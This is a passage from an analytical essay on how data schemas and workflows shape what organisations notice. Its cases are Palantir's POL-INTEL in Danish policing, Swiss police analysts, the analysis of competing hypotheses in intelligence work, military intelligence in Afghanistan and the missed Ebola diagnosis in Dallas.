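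Palantir also stresses that customers can control access to each piece of data. For example, the police intelligence database records gang membership, and the head of an anti-gang unit sees it when he looks someone up in Finder. A patrol officer who looks up the same man sees his date of birth and criminal cases but not his gang membership, because a policy hides that attribute from most of the force. There are sensible reasons for the policy, but it is in tension with the platform's original motto, which a former data protection officer remembered as "the police should know what the police know". The head of the dispatch centre, by contrast, said that some of his colleagues "must not know everything".

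The platform's auditing system, Munin, logs every action and stores about 22 million entries a week. The Los Angeles database of chronic offenders kept no such log. The Danish police's data protection staff aim to check a sample of users in every district once a year. They look for officers who have searched for themselves, their relatives, their neighbours or people on the other side of the country.

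In October 2022 Karlsson watched an officer open the record of a person of interest. Hundreds of icons appeared around it for cars, past addresses, cases and relatives. The officer clicked on one to show a link to a suspected accomplice and said, "Oh no, it is the mother." Access controls had not prevented her addresses and vehicles from appearing on the screen, ready to open. He went back at once, applied a filter and found the accomplice.

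This is only one incident, and it seems to have caused no harm. But before POL-INTEL, he would have had to deliberately open several registers to gather the same facts about her. The family link came from a civilian register the state keeps for ordinary administration. Once the ontology included that link, the network diagram put a woman nobody suspected next to her son's or daughter's criminal cases. A schema can therefore lead the police to notice people they did not intend to look at, as well as to miss things.

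The controls on POL-INTEL also don't cover the databases it copies from. One of these, POLSAS, has looser restrictions, although much of the data is the same. A police employee who needed figures on youth crime in one municipality requested them through POLSAS. He received the names, addresses and identification numbers of the children involved, some as young as ten, and details of what each had done.

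Munin can only log what people do inside the platform. When a man whom Karlsson calls Yaqub asked the police for their record of a day when officers had stopped him, they replied that POLSAS had nothing registered for that date. Yaqub also said that a police report described officers shouting about guns as they broke the window of his brother's car, but that the car's cameras had recorded no such shout. Both problems arose when officers wrote a report or chose not to, so neither a log of searches nor a change to the ontology could have revealed them.

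### Who can change the ontology

A senior intelligence analyst was much less happy with the arrangement than Palantir's engineer. He told Karlsson that the police helped decide how the data was structured, but that to some extent Palantir was structuring it for them. If he wanted a different structure, he said, "it can't be possible because the system is built on a specific ontology".

He also worried that if the police wanted to change supplier, Palantir might hand back the data in a structure nobody else could understand and leave them to work it out themselves. Karlsson notes that when New York's police cancelled their contract, Palantir refused to transfer data that the department had produced within Gotham.

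Galis and Karlsson (2024) write from the analyst's perspective in *A world of Palantir*. They interviewed Palantir engineers and police users, and argue that the company imposed a new ontology. In their view, this ontology brings political and commercial choices into the police and changes which skills belong to officers and which to the platform. Their article comes from the same research project as the thesis and uses some of the same material, so it is not independent confirmation.

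The engineer and the analyst may both be right. A customer can choose and name the types but still has to describe everything as typed objects with links between them. Other companies' software has the same limit, as Winograd had accepted in the 1990s. A particular problem with licensed platforms is that the customer may need the supplier's help to change the typology after finding out what was wrong with the first version.

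The Danish police depend on Palantir to a limited extent. POL-INTEL works from copies, so ending the contract would leave POLSAS and the other registers untouched. The police would probably lose the links between the registers, along with whatever analysts had saved or added by hand. The analyst's own specialist unit had already moved most of its work from POL-INTEL to open-source tools, whose code anyone can read, but patrol officers who use Finder can't do the same.

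His complaint also gives no example of a crime or pattern that the police missed because of the ontology, so we cannot test whether a workable alternative would have revealed one. The complaint is good evidence that the supplier's data model limited what a skilled user could do, but weak evidence of how much harm this did.

### Whether the platform changed policing

Karlsson interprets his material through the French philosopher Louis Althusser, who held that ideology works by addressing people in roles that they come to occupy. For example, a policeman who shouts "Hey, you there!" turns a passer-by into a suspect. Karlsson argues that Palantir's ontology similarly assigns people roles through code. Nicholas has a career and likes designer shoes, but in POL-INTEL he can only be a suspect, a witness, a bystander or some other figure in a police case. On this reading, analysts fill the gaps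 in the data with an ideology of security.

The platform reduces people to their dealings with the police, as a card index does and as POLSAS did in the 1980s. A theory that applies equally to every police record cannot show whether Palantir's ontology made officers notice more or less than before. That would require comparing similar investigations with and without the platform, which was not Karlsson's aim. His interviews and observations are most useful where they describe particular steps, such as the choice among three crime codes, because those descriptions do not depend on accepting Althusser's theory.

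The thesis also contains plenty of evidence that the software changed less than its supporters or critics expected. Officers kept much of their freedom to decide whom to stop. A man whom Karlsson calls Ahmed often drove leased cars, which the register lists under the leasing company. Ahmed therefore thought the officers who pulled him over could have known only his skin colour and the car he was in. If he is right, the bias in those stops came before anyone looked at a database. It could still affect later searches, because the officers might then enter the stop in POLSAS.

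Analysts could recommend where to patrol but could not order anyone to go there. According to the head of the dispatch centre, patrols often set out with a task from the analysts and abandoned it when an emergency call came in. A senior analyst said, "I can't do anything with Palantir that I couldn't do before", though he could do it faster. He thought the platform was very efficient for sending a car to the right address but did not help predict the next burglary.

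In June 2018 the police announced two arrests that they credited to POL-INTEL, one in a rape case and the other of a pickpocket at Aarhus railway station. The newspaper *Politiken* asked whether a pickpocket really called for a cyber weapon. In an internal report in November 2019, the police acknowledged that several planned benefits had not appeared or were smaller than expected. They attributed this to users who needed time to adjust and to an organisation still learning to work from intelligence. These explanations may be fair, but they make it hard to say what result would have counted as a failure of the platform.

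The police had also postponed connecting four of the platform's twelve intended data sources, and by the time of the thesis two were still missing, the cameras that read number plates and the system for telephone data. The telephone data had a more serious fault, which the police discovered while reviewing their search for the killer of Emilie Meng, a teenager murdered in 2016. The program that converted files from telephone companies had a time limit so that investigators would not have to wait too long. When the time ran out, the program sent whatever it had converted, and the rest did not always follow. An early estimate put the number of criminal cases with possibly damaged or missing data at 10,000, but the police later cut that figure substantially.

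Investigators use this data to work out where a suspect's phone was. Someone who received an incomplete file could have concluded that a phone had never been near the scene. Better categories would not have helped, because the data itself was missing. If the police had connected the source to POL-INTEL on schedule, the platform would have given more people the same incomplete data.

### Categories that analysts make for themselves

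A Danish analyst who searches under three crime codes and reads through the results for similar thefts creates a category that the official codes lack. *Adding Government to Proof* (Leese, 2025) found that this is a large part of an analyst's job. Leese spent a week in a Swiss cantonal police department and drew on 19 interviews from 2023 and 2024 with police officers, analysts, prosecutors, statisticians and others. As far as the study describes, the department did not use Palantir's ontology, so the problem of missing categories is not limited to one supplier.

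Swiss police reports combine fixed fields, such as date and place, with long passages in the officer's own words. Officers write the reports for prosecutors and judges, who need a full account of one case, while analysts need the same few facts about thousands of cases. Leese, using terms from the statistician Alain Desrosières, describes this as a conflict between data as proof and data as a means of government.

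One request concerned suicides and attempted suicides by jumping, for which the reports had no category. The analyst began by searching for words such as "bridge", "tower" and "height", but this could miss cases. When somebody reports a person on a bridge, the person may be gone by the time a patrol arrives, and the officers may record only a street address and that they found nobody. To count such a case, the analyst had to know which places in the city to look for and combine addresses, map positions and keywords.

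The schema already had a tick box for sexualised violence, but officers did not always use it. An analyst recalled that a quarter of the data for one study came from reports in which officers had described the offence in the free text and left the box empty. Anyone who counted only the ticked boxes would have missed those reports.

As a remedy, the department's analysis division designed a form with many more boxes, but the proposal mostly failed, and officers got new guidelines and training instead. Some of the analysts themselves had doubts about extra boxes. One said that such a form really records only "which officer ticked which box at which moment in time". Another expected officers to become indifferent and tick the boxes carelessly. A data manager who had trained as a police officer admitted that he had never cared about the field for the relationship between victim and offender,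 because he thought that was for the prosecutor to work out.

This is strong evidence against the idea that an institution can notice only what its schema has categories for. But the Swiss analysts built their categories to answer a particular request and then discarded them, so the next request started from nothing, and a pattern that nobody had asked about went unnoticed in the text. The analysts also relied on personal knowledge, such as familiarity with the city's bridges, which they could not easily pass on to a successor or build into a search program.

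Software can do some of the reading. The Swiss department was experimenting with programs that extract names, places and events from reports, but had not got far at the time of the study. In Leeds, researchers applied topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, to police descriptions of household burglaries. CDRC's *Can creative writing catch criminals* describes how they found 21 methods of burglary within that one official category and built an application that shows where and when each occurs. Nobody had to choose the 21 groups in advance or add a box to the form. The method still relied on officers writing down how the thief got in, and the program would have had very little to group if an officer had written only "entry at rear".

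## Intelligence analysis: the evidence matrix and the enemy-centred database

Unlike police analysts grouping known thefts by similarity, intelligence analysts often have to work out what has happened, or what a foreign government is about to do, from a few reports that fit several explanations. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised a method for this called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book based mostly on articles he wrote for the agency between 1978 and 1986. Analysts using ACH set out their evidence in a grid, which works like a small schema for judgements instead of records.

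Heuer thought that analysts tend to pick the explanation they find most likely and then check whether the evidence supports it. It usually does, but they fail to notice that much of the same evidence also supports other explanations. Psychologists use the term confirmation bias for the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The attacks of September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003 both followed serious intelligence failures. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), a US law of 2004 then required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques. ACH is one of the best known, and the American and British governments both recommend it in their handbooks.

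### How the matrix works

The book's chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, gives eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who think differently.
2. List the evidence, including assumptions and anything one would expect to see but has not seen.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Work along each row, marking whether the item is consistent with each hypothesis.
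4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and delete items that do not help to tell them apart.
5. Work down the columns and rank the hypotheses. The one with the fewest minuses is probably the likeliest.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the first.
8. Say what future events would change the conclusion.

The pluses carry little weight in step 5 because an analyst can list plenty of consistent evidence for almost any reasonable hypothesis. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill, but it does not help a doctor much in deciding which illness the patient has.

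Suppose a neighbouring country moves a tank brigade to a town on its border. An analyst thinks of three explanations: an exercise, an invasion, or a bluff to gain an advantage in trade talks. A colleague later suggests that the brigade has come to put down unrest in the town, and the last column of the table is for this fourth explanation.

| Evidence | Exercise | Invasion | Bluff | Unrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
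| State media did not announce the move | − | + | − | + |
| No field hospital came with the brigade | + | − | + | + |
| The brigade has fuel for only a week | + | − | + | + |
| The tanks carry full loads of anti-tank shells | − | + | + | − |
| The brigade's roadblocks face the town, not the border | − | − | − | + |
| Number of minuses | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With only the first three columns, the bluff ranks first. The roadblocks count equally against all three explanations, so they do not help the analyst choose between them. An analyst who followed step 4 literally would delete that row, leaving the bluff with one minus and the others with two each.

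When the colleague suggests unrest, it ranks first in the full matrix because it has one minus and the bluff has two. But if the analyst has already deleted the roadblocks row, unrest and the bluff tie at one minus each. That row was the best sign that an explanation was missing. A careful analyst could still recover it, because Heuer advises keeping deleted items on a separate list.

Adding a column does not change the number of minuses in the other columns. This is an advantage over the fault trees in the car experiments, where people gave most of the missing causes' share to the causes they could see. The new explanation can still alter the old columns indirectly, by leading the analyst to look for new evidence, such as arrests in the town. But if nobody thinks of unrest, the analyst will report that the brigade is probably bluffing.

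Heuer's example of a missing hypothesis is India's nuclear tests in 1998. American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon. He argues that analysts using ACH would have included the hypothesis that India was planning a test and hiding its preparations, which a lack of visible preparations could not rule out. His argument is plausible, but it is much easier to identify the missing hypothesis after the event.

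### What the software can store

*ACH0* (Good, Shrager and colleagues, 2004) describes an early program for the method, which a team at the Palo Alto Research Center built with Heuer. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes the center's later version, in which users choose every rating from a fixed list. They rate each item of evidence as high, medium or low for credibility and relevance, and rate its consistency with each hypothesis on a five-point scale. The program converts these ratings to numbers and calculates an inconsistency score for each hypothesis.

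The common version of the scoring uses a scale from −2 for "highly inconsistent" to 2 for "highly consistent", and counts only the negative numbers. Mandel and colleagues give an example in which one hypothesis has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The second ranks higher, although almost nothing supports it.

The ranking can also depend on how readily an analyst uses the −2 rating. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count weakly against hypothesis A and three items count somewhat more strongly against B. All three rate each item against A as −1, for a total of −5. The first analyst rates each item against B as −2, for a total of −6, and so ranks A first. The second gives two ratings of −2 and one of −1, so A and B tie. The third thinks the items are not quite strong enough for −2, rates each as −1 for a total of −3, and ranks B first. Their rankings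 differ because the scale has no rating between −1 and −2.

The matrix has no separate field for a hypothesis's base rate, which is how common it is before anyone looks at the evidence. It also has none for whether two items repeat the same information, as when two newspapers report one rumour. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment in which people using ACH rated two perfectly correlated items as if they were independent. Making the duplication more obvious made the error worse.

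### An explosion with three possible causes

Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested the method on 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) later published the experiment in a journal under the same title. The participants read about the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa. Nobody has conclusively established its cause, and the participants considered three explanations: a crewman had rammed the powder bags too far into the gun, friction had caused a spark, or the gun captain had hidden an incendiary device.

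Everyone received 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds of 15, and divided 100 points among the explanations after each round. The researchers chose the evidence so that the first two rounds favoured ramming and the device, but by the end friction had the least evidence against it. Twelve participants took a tutorial in ACH and filled in a matrix as they read. The other twelve filled one in only at the end.

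After the last round, both groups still ranked ramming first, with an average of 36 points in the ACH group and 43 in the other. Friction averaged 32 and 29. The difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers also measured how closely people's ratings of new evidence followed what they already believed, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among people with no experience of intelligence work, the figure was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it, which suggests that the matrix greatly reduced their bias. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither result is reliable, because the comparisons involve groups of five and seven people. If the pattern is real, the method reduces bias in beginners but does little for the professionals it was meant for.

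### Fifty British analysts and four tribes

A larger experiment used 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organisation, who had worked as analysts for 14 months on average. A randomly chosen half took a half-day course in ACH before the test, and the rest took it afterwards. Mandel and colleagues report the probabilities the analysts gave. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines their written working.

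The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The Acanda made up 5% of the region's population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. The analysts also read twelve facts about the man, such as his age group and languages, and what percentage of each tribe shared each trait. Combining all of this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a 46% chance that he was Conda, 31% Dengo, 15% Bango and 8% Acanda. (The calculation treats the twelve traits as independent within each tribe.)

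| | Trained in ACH | Not yet trained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all twelve facts as relevant | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which facts best separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |

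Analysts who used the evidence matrix covered more of the facts and were much better at rating how useful each one was, but they were no more likely to get the right answer.

One likely reason is that so few of them used the population shares. An analyst who weighed all twelve facts perfectly but ignored the shares would rank the Acanda first at 36%, just ahead of the Conda at 33%. Including the shares puts the Acanda last, because their share is so small.

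This is fairly good evidence that leaving an attribute out of a form can lead people to ignore it, since everyone had read the shares in the scenario. It is not conclusive, because the trained group had also taken a course that gave no guidance on base rates, and the course may have mattered more than the layout. Sixteen of the untrained analysts drew a matrix unprompted, and at least four of them must also have used the shares, so a grid does not prevent analysts from using them. Using the shares was not enough to ensure a correct answer, since only a third of the untrained analysts chose the right tribe.

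The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but both groups gave totals far above that, as the physicians in Tel Aviv did when they judged a heart patient's chances. The ACH group's total was higher and its average error slightly larger, but with 25 people in each group these differences could be due to chance. When the analysts judged only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the totals were close to 100% in both groups.

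### Later tests

Karvetski and Mandel tried to make the task more realistic. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, who were not analysts, to decide in six cases whether graffiti was the work of a gang member or a street artist. The evidence used phrases such as "highly likely" and came from informants of varying reliability. Participants who used the Palo Alto software were no more consistent in their judgements than the others on any of several tests. They also gave weight to evidence that should have favoured neither explanation.

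Karvetski and Mandel summarise another experiment, in which people judged probabilities before and after using ACH. The method made their answers less coherent but not significantly more accurate. Karvetski and Mandel also cite a 2019 study by Whitesmith, who found that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias in an intelligence scenario. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) could not show a reduction, because participants in both groups leaned towards evidence that cleared the suspect. Those told to use ACH did not seem to apply it properly.

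Together, the tests suggest that ACH makes people go through the evidence more thoroughly but does not make their conclusions more accurate. Some evidence indicates that it makes their probability estimates less coherent. The evidence that it reduces bias comes mainly from the few beginners in the battleship experiment.

Most of these experiments also gave participants the hypotheses, so they did not test step 1, where an analyst might have thought of unrest in the border town or a hidden nuclear test. Dhami and colleagues describe two small studies that counted the hypotheses participants came up with. The participants were 27 junior engineers, and those using ACH did not consistently think of more hypotheses than those using other techniques.

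Mandel and colleagues had more success adjusting the analysts' estimates arithmetically. They adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged the results across all 50 analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. Averaging just three analysts' estimates gave much of the benefit. Part of this gain did not depend on expertise, because averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' estimates also ranked the four tribes more accurately, which averaging random numbers did not.

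### A record that others can challenge

Defenders of ACH can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. Heuer accepts that no procedure guarantees a correct answer, and tells the analyst that "You, not the matrix, must make the decision". The matrix leaves an audit trail, so a colleague who disagrees with the conclusion can find the cell where their opinions differ.

The British experiment gives this argument some support. Dhami and colleagues could check the conclusions of all 25 trained analysts against their working, but only 16 of the untrained analysts had left enough on paper to check. However, nine of the trained analysts reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, and only one applied the rating scale consistently to every item. Heuer advises analysts who disagree with their matrix to add whatever is missing from it. Otherwise, a reviewer would be challenging reasoning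 that the analyst had not followed.

It is also unclear whether colleagues make good use of the record. In one study that Dhami and colleagues review, nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. All groups showed confirmation bias, and it was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. No group worked without ACH, so the study cannot show whether the method helped members challenge each other.

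Another objection is that real intelligence problems do not come with exact percentages. Mandel and colleagues agree, but see no reason why a method that fails on a tidy problem should work on a messy one. Their reply is reasonable with regard to accuracy, but a written record is probably more useful in an investigation that lasts months and passes between several people than in a training exercise.

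The tests also measure ACH as analysts use it, which is often not how Heuer designed it. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts ranked the tribes solely by the evidence against them, while 19 counted the evidence on both sides. The method in a British defence handbook is to score how likely each item of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and then add up the scores, which counts the supporting evidence that Heuer wanted analysts to discount.

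### What military intelligence recorded in Afghanistan

An analyst can only fill a matrix with evidence that reaches the office. In January 2010 Major General Michael Flynn, the senior intelligence officer of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, publicly complained that the wrong evidence was arriving. Flynn, Pottinger and Batchelor (2010) wrote in *Fixing Intel* that after eight years of war American intelligence was "only marginally relevant to the overall strategy". They published the paper through the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and told readers to treat it as a directive. According to CENTCOM, the US military command for the region, a Pentagon spokesman praised it as "candid, critical self-assessment".

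A battalion's intelligence office read and summarised three main kinds of report, all of which dealt mainly with the enemy. Human intelligence came from informants and other people, and signals intelligence came from intercepted communications. "Significant activity" reports described roadside bombs and other violent incidents. Higher up, analysts drew diagrams of insurgent networks and recommended people to capture or kill, while drones searched the countryside for anyone burying bombs.

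Headquarters received much less information about the people whose support the strategy depended on. Officers in the field wanted to know which markets and mosques drew the largest crowds, whether a contractor was building the irrigation project he had been paid for, and whether a road they planned to pave was the busiest. When the White House ordered a project on important districts, analysts could barely find enough information for basic assessments.

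Most of this information had been written down. Flynn and colleagues mention patrol reports, census data, opinion polls, summaries of local radio broadcasts and minutes of meetings with farmers and tribal leaders. Soldiers and civilians had typed up terabytes of material, but few people were responsible for collecting it and passing it on. It stayed on hard drives, obscure websites or the separate networks of a 44-nation coalition.

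Nobody kept a central record of the thousands of development projects in the country. In one southern village, women destroyed a well that foreigners had paid for, because walking to the river for water had been their only chance to meet. Swedish troops in the north found that a new well could drain water from a neighbouring tribe's land, so they began repairing old wells instead. An aid worker planning a well elsewhere had no easy way to learn about either case.

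### Categories, priorities and people

This gap has at least three possible explanations. The first is the design of the databases. A form for reporting violent incidents has no obvious place for a quarrel over water, and without a shared record of projects nobody could search for every well that had caused trouble. These are a missing entity and a missing identifier, much like the van in the town's burglary records. But Flynn and colleagues do not examine the databases' fields or compare designs. They regard the lack of a common database as a serious but surmountable obstacle, and call the main problems "attitudinal, cultural, and human".

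The second explanation is that commanders did not ask about the population. The paper's main example is a Marine battalion that arrived in Nawa, a farming district in Helmand province, in July 2009. Its commander did ask who held power locally and what people were quarrelling about. The Marines learned that the Taliban had pushed aside the village elders, who resented it but were afraid to say so. The battalion then worked with the district governor to restore the elders' council. Colonel Christopher Kolenda, who had taken a similar approach when he led a cavalry squadron in the east, said that intelligence "automatically defaults to focusing on the enemy" unless the commander sets other priorities.

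General Stanley McChrystal took command of the force in June 2009 and asked its intelligence centres to cover the population as well as insurgents. His deputy sent the regional commands a long list of questions about local government and development, but six months later Flynn and colleagues found that change was still too slow. Some intelligence officers argued that these subjects belonged to the civil affairs staff, but that staff did not have enough analysts to cover them.

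The third explanation is where the analysts worked and whom they talked to. Hundreds were in brigade and regional headquarters, and very few of them studied the population. Battalions knew their districts well but had too few people to write everything up. In Nawa, the battalion sent its analysts to the companies, and the companies assigned riflemen to help them full time. For the first weeks they had no data network, so each analyst read the day's findings over the radio every night. An officer typed them into one report and sent back new questions.

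Nawa is evidence that a unit can learn about local politics without a better database. It is less helpful for choosing between the other two explanations, because the battalion changed its priorities and moved its analysts at the same time. McChrystal's experience suggests that both changes were necessary, since he changed the priorities but left most of the analysts where they were. The Marines may also have benefited from having no standard forms to fill in. Testing that would require comparing units with the same orders and staff but different reporting systems.

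Bomb incidents in Nawa fell by 90% in five months, but it is unclear how much the intelligence contributed. 800 Marines had also just arrived, the governor was unusually capable, and there was one soldier, Marine or policeman for every 50 residents. Flynn and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons between units are anecdotal.

### Reporters for each district

The remedy proposed in *Fixing Intel* was mostly about people. Selected analysts would travel between units like journalists, collect what others had already written, and bring it back to new Stability Operations Information Centers. "Information brokers" at the centres would store the material and send it to anyone who needed it, by email or on a CD if the networks did not connect. State Department civilians would lead the centres in the south and east, which would have a room where aid workers without security clearance could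 talk to analysts.

The plan also divided analysts' work by district instead of by topic. Analysts had specialised in topics such as drug trafficking or local government across a whole province. Under the plan, each would cover a few important districts and write about everything that happened there, ideally with an update every six weeks. Flynn and colleagues compared this to a newspaper that assigns one reporter to each football team, instead of one to all the linebackers in the league and another to all the punters.

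They also wanted long written reports instead of slides and colour-coded spreadsheets. A written report can explain why a village's women destroyed a well, while a spreadsheet of projects might list the well only as "damaged". But written reports are harder to count or search, as the Swiss police analysts found with officers' free text.

Organising the work by district would hide some things too. A smuggling route that crosses six districts might appear as a minor detail in six separate reports, just as the burglaries at Mill Lane and Dock Street appeared on different sergeants' screens. Flynn and colleagues expected specialists to find such patterns later by comparing the district reports, but they could do this only if each district's analyst had thought the smuggling worth mentioning.

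## The missed Ebola case in Dallas and the hospital's electronic record

In September 2014, Thomas Eric Duncan went to Texas Health Presbyterian Hospital in Dallas, five days after arriving from Liberia during the largest known Ebola epidemic. A nurse typed in his electronic record that he came from Africa. His doctor opened the record that night, but diagnosed sinusitis and sent him home. Duncan had Ebola and died on 8 October. Two of his nurses caught the virus from him, and both survived.

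### Five hours in the emergency department

*Delayed diagnosis, then workplace infections* gives the times of the first visit, based on information from the hospital and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Time, 25–26 September | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:37 pm | Duncan arrives. |
| 11:36 pm | A triage nurse records abdominal pain, dizziness, nausea, a new headache and a temperature of 100.1°F (37.8°C), but does not ask about travel. |
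| 12:05 am | Duncan goes to a treatment room. A doctor opens his record and visits him, but does not examine him yet. |
| 12:33 am | A second nurse asks about travel and types "came from Africa 9/20/14". The software prompts her to tell the doctor in person, and she does not. |
| Soon afterwards | The doctor opens the record again and examines Duncan, who describes himself as a local resident. |
| 1:24 am | The doctor gives him a strong painkiller. A scan shows nothing worrying, but blood tests show low platelets and a mildly raised liver enzyme. |
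| 3:02 am | His temperature is 103.0°F (39.4°C). |
| 3:32 am | His temperature is 101.2°F (38.4°C). |
| 3:37 am | He goes home with antibiotics. |

Duncan gave different answers to different staff. He told the triage nurse that he felt nauseous and told the doctor that he did not. He told the second nurse about Africa, while the doctor or an assistant noted that he was from the Dallas area. His answers about Africa and Dallas may both have been truthful, since he was staying in a Dallas apartment and "Where are you from?" is a different question from "Have you travelled?" But those two answers went into separate parts of the record, and the software did not compare them.

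Monegain, in *Expert panel on what went wrong at THR*, writes that Duncan reportedly told the nurse he had been in Liberia. If so, she left out the most useful detail when she typed "Africa", since only three countries there had the large epidemic. A list of countries on the screen would have prevented the omission.

The doctor, Joseph Howard Meier, later said he had not known Duncan's home country or that his temperature had reached 103°F. The Associated Press's *Dallas Ebola Patient's ER Doctor Missed High Fever* (2014) quotes him on the temperature: "It appears in the chart, but I did not see it."

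### The hospital's two explanations

On 2 October the hospital published an account of the visit, which CBS DFW's *Hospital Releases Details Of Ebola Patient's First Visit* reprints in full. The hospital blamed a flaw in how the separate workflows for nurses and doctors interacted in its electronic record. The designers had put the screening questions, including the one about travel, in the nurses' workflow because a standing order let nurses give flu vaccines without asking a doctor each time. The travel history "would not automatically appear in the physician's standard workflow".

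The next evening the hospital withdrew this explanation. It said there had been no flaw and that the travel history was available to the whole team, "including within the physician's workflow", Time reported.

These statements conflict less than they appear to, because a doctor may be able to click through to a fact that does not appear on the screen the doctor normally uses. According to an expert panel that the hospital's parent company, Texas Health Resources, convened in 2015, anyone on the clinical staff could open the travel history, but they had to look beyond the standard assessment screen and into the flu screening section. In a passage that Monegain quotes, the panel wrote that this took "extra and non-intuitive steps".

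Carl Dvorak, the president of Epic Systems, which made the software, gave a different account. He said in Health Data Management's *Epic Defends Integrity of EHR System at Texas Hospital* that the travel history was "obviously" on the opening screen of the doctor's workflow. Without a screenshot from that night to settle the matter, the panel's account is more convincing. Epic had a product to defend, and Dvorak said in the same interview that he did not know whether the doctor had read the nurse's note. Although the panel worked for the hospital's owner, which had its own interest in blaming the software, it criticised the hospital's staff and managers at length. The hospital also said on 2 October that it had moved the travel question to a section that both workflows shared, which would have been pointless if doctors already saw the answer when they opened the record.

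Neither account establishes what Meier looked at. The hospital's timeline for a congressional committee, quoted in *Congressional committee releases timeline detailing how Presbyterian treated Ebola patient* (2014), states that "the record does not show which information the physician read". Even a log of every click, like the one the Danish police keep, would show only which screens he opened.

### Whether a better screen would have been enough

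The case passes the first parts of the test for attributing a failure to a schema or workflow. The hospital had the information, and the default workflow probably hid it, since the schema had an attribute for travel and the nurse had filled it in. A workable alternative was also already in use at another Dallas hospital, Parkland Memorial. *Dallas County protocol could let Ebola carriers slip through the system* (2014) reports that Parkland changed its intake procedure shortly after a CDC alert on 1 August. Staff there asked every patient about travel to the affected parts of West Africa and immediately isolated anyone who answered yes.

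Parkland's procedure required staff to ask a question early and act on the answer, and the second requirement may have mattered more. The nurse who recorded Duncan's travel "attached no further significance" to it, according to the hospital's timeline. Moving her entry to the doctor's screen would have shown it to someone with more training who was also not looking for Ebola. The panel found that Meier had not asked about travel partly because he did not think it important given Duncan's symptoms.

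In July, the CDC had advised doctors to consider Ebola in anyone with a fever who had recently been in an affected country. But Dallas County had its own screening tool, and the hospital had a copy. The tool would have classified a patient with the history and symptoms of Duncan's first visit as not currently suspected of having Ebola, with no test needed. A doctor who saw "Africa", asked which country and then followed the county's tool could still have sent Duncan home.

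Duncan's return by ambulance on 28 September suggests that the travel history could make a large difference. The paramedics told the hospital on the way that he had been in Liberia, and within fifteen minutes of his arrival a doctor had noted this and ordered an Ebola test. But he also had diarrhoea by then, so comparing this visit with his first doesn't show how much of the difference was due to his travel history and how much to his symptoms.

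The nurse's silence is harder to classify. The software had prompted her to speak to the doctor, but the panel concluded that she said nothing because the information was already in the record. Luis Saldana, the hospital group's chief medical information officer, said that such a record "can create the illusion of communication", according to Healthcare Innovation's *How the Texas Health Resources informatics team responded to Ebola crisis*. If that is what happened, the record contributed to the miss in a way that has little to do with screen layout, because the nurse assumed that entering a fact was the same as passing it on, while the doctor relied on his own questions.

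Managers may have made a similar assumption. Varga (2014), the hospital group's chief clinical officer, told Congress in *Testimony of Dr. Daniel Varga* that an email on 1 August had reminded emergency department leaders that the record included a travel question for every patient. Anyone who checked would have found the question on the form and an answer to it in Duncan's record.

The panel listed several causes outside the software. Relias Media's *A tragedy of errors* (2015) reports that the emergency department had not finished its Ebola training, was busy launching a trauma programme, and had shortened its triage process to improve patient satisfaction. Doctors also had little reason to expect Ebola. *Ebola Virus Disease Cluster in the United States* (Chevalier, Chung and colleagues, 2014) notes that American hospitals had treated only four Ebola patients before Duncan, all of them diagnosed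 in West Africa before they arrived.

Experts disagreed about how much the record was to blame. Fierce Healthcare's *Suggestions wanted, provided in improving EHRs to better screen for Ebola* reports that Kenneth Mandl of Harvard Medical School argued it had performed "exactly as expected", because its designers had in mind typical patients, for whom travel rarely matters. AJN Off the Charts' *Nurse informaticists address Texas Ebola case, EHR design questions* describes a general sense among specialists that the design followed best practice. That is a fair defence of the designers, but a conventional layout can still hide a fact. Mandl's point also explains why default workflows are most likely to fail with unusual patients.

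Upadhyay, Sittig and Singh (2014), in *Ebola US Patient Zero*, treat the case as both a diagnostic error and a poor use of electronic records. They agree that these records have major usability problems, but insist that they are tools that cannot replace basic history-taking, examination and critical thinking. In their view, doctors and healthcare organisations must take responsibility for diagnostic errors, with help from national programmes and software developers. This seems about right for Dallas, where the layout probably made the miss more likely, but one spoken sentence from the nurse or one more question from the doctor would have made up for it.

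### A fever on the board

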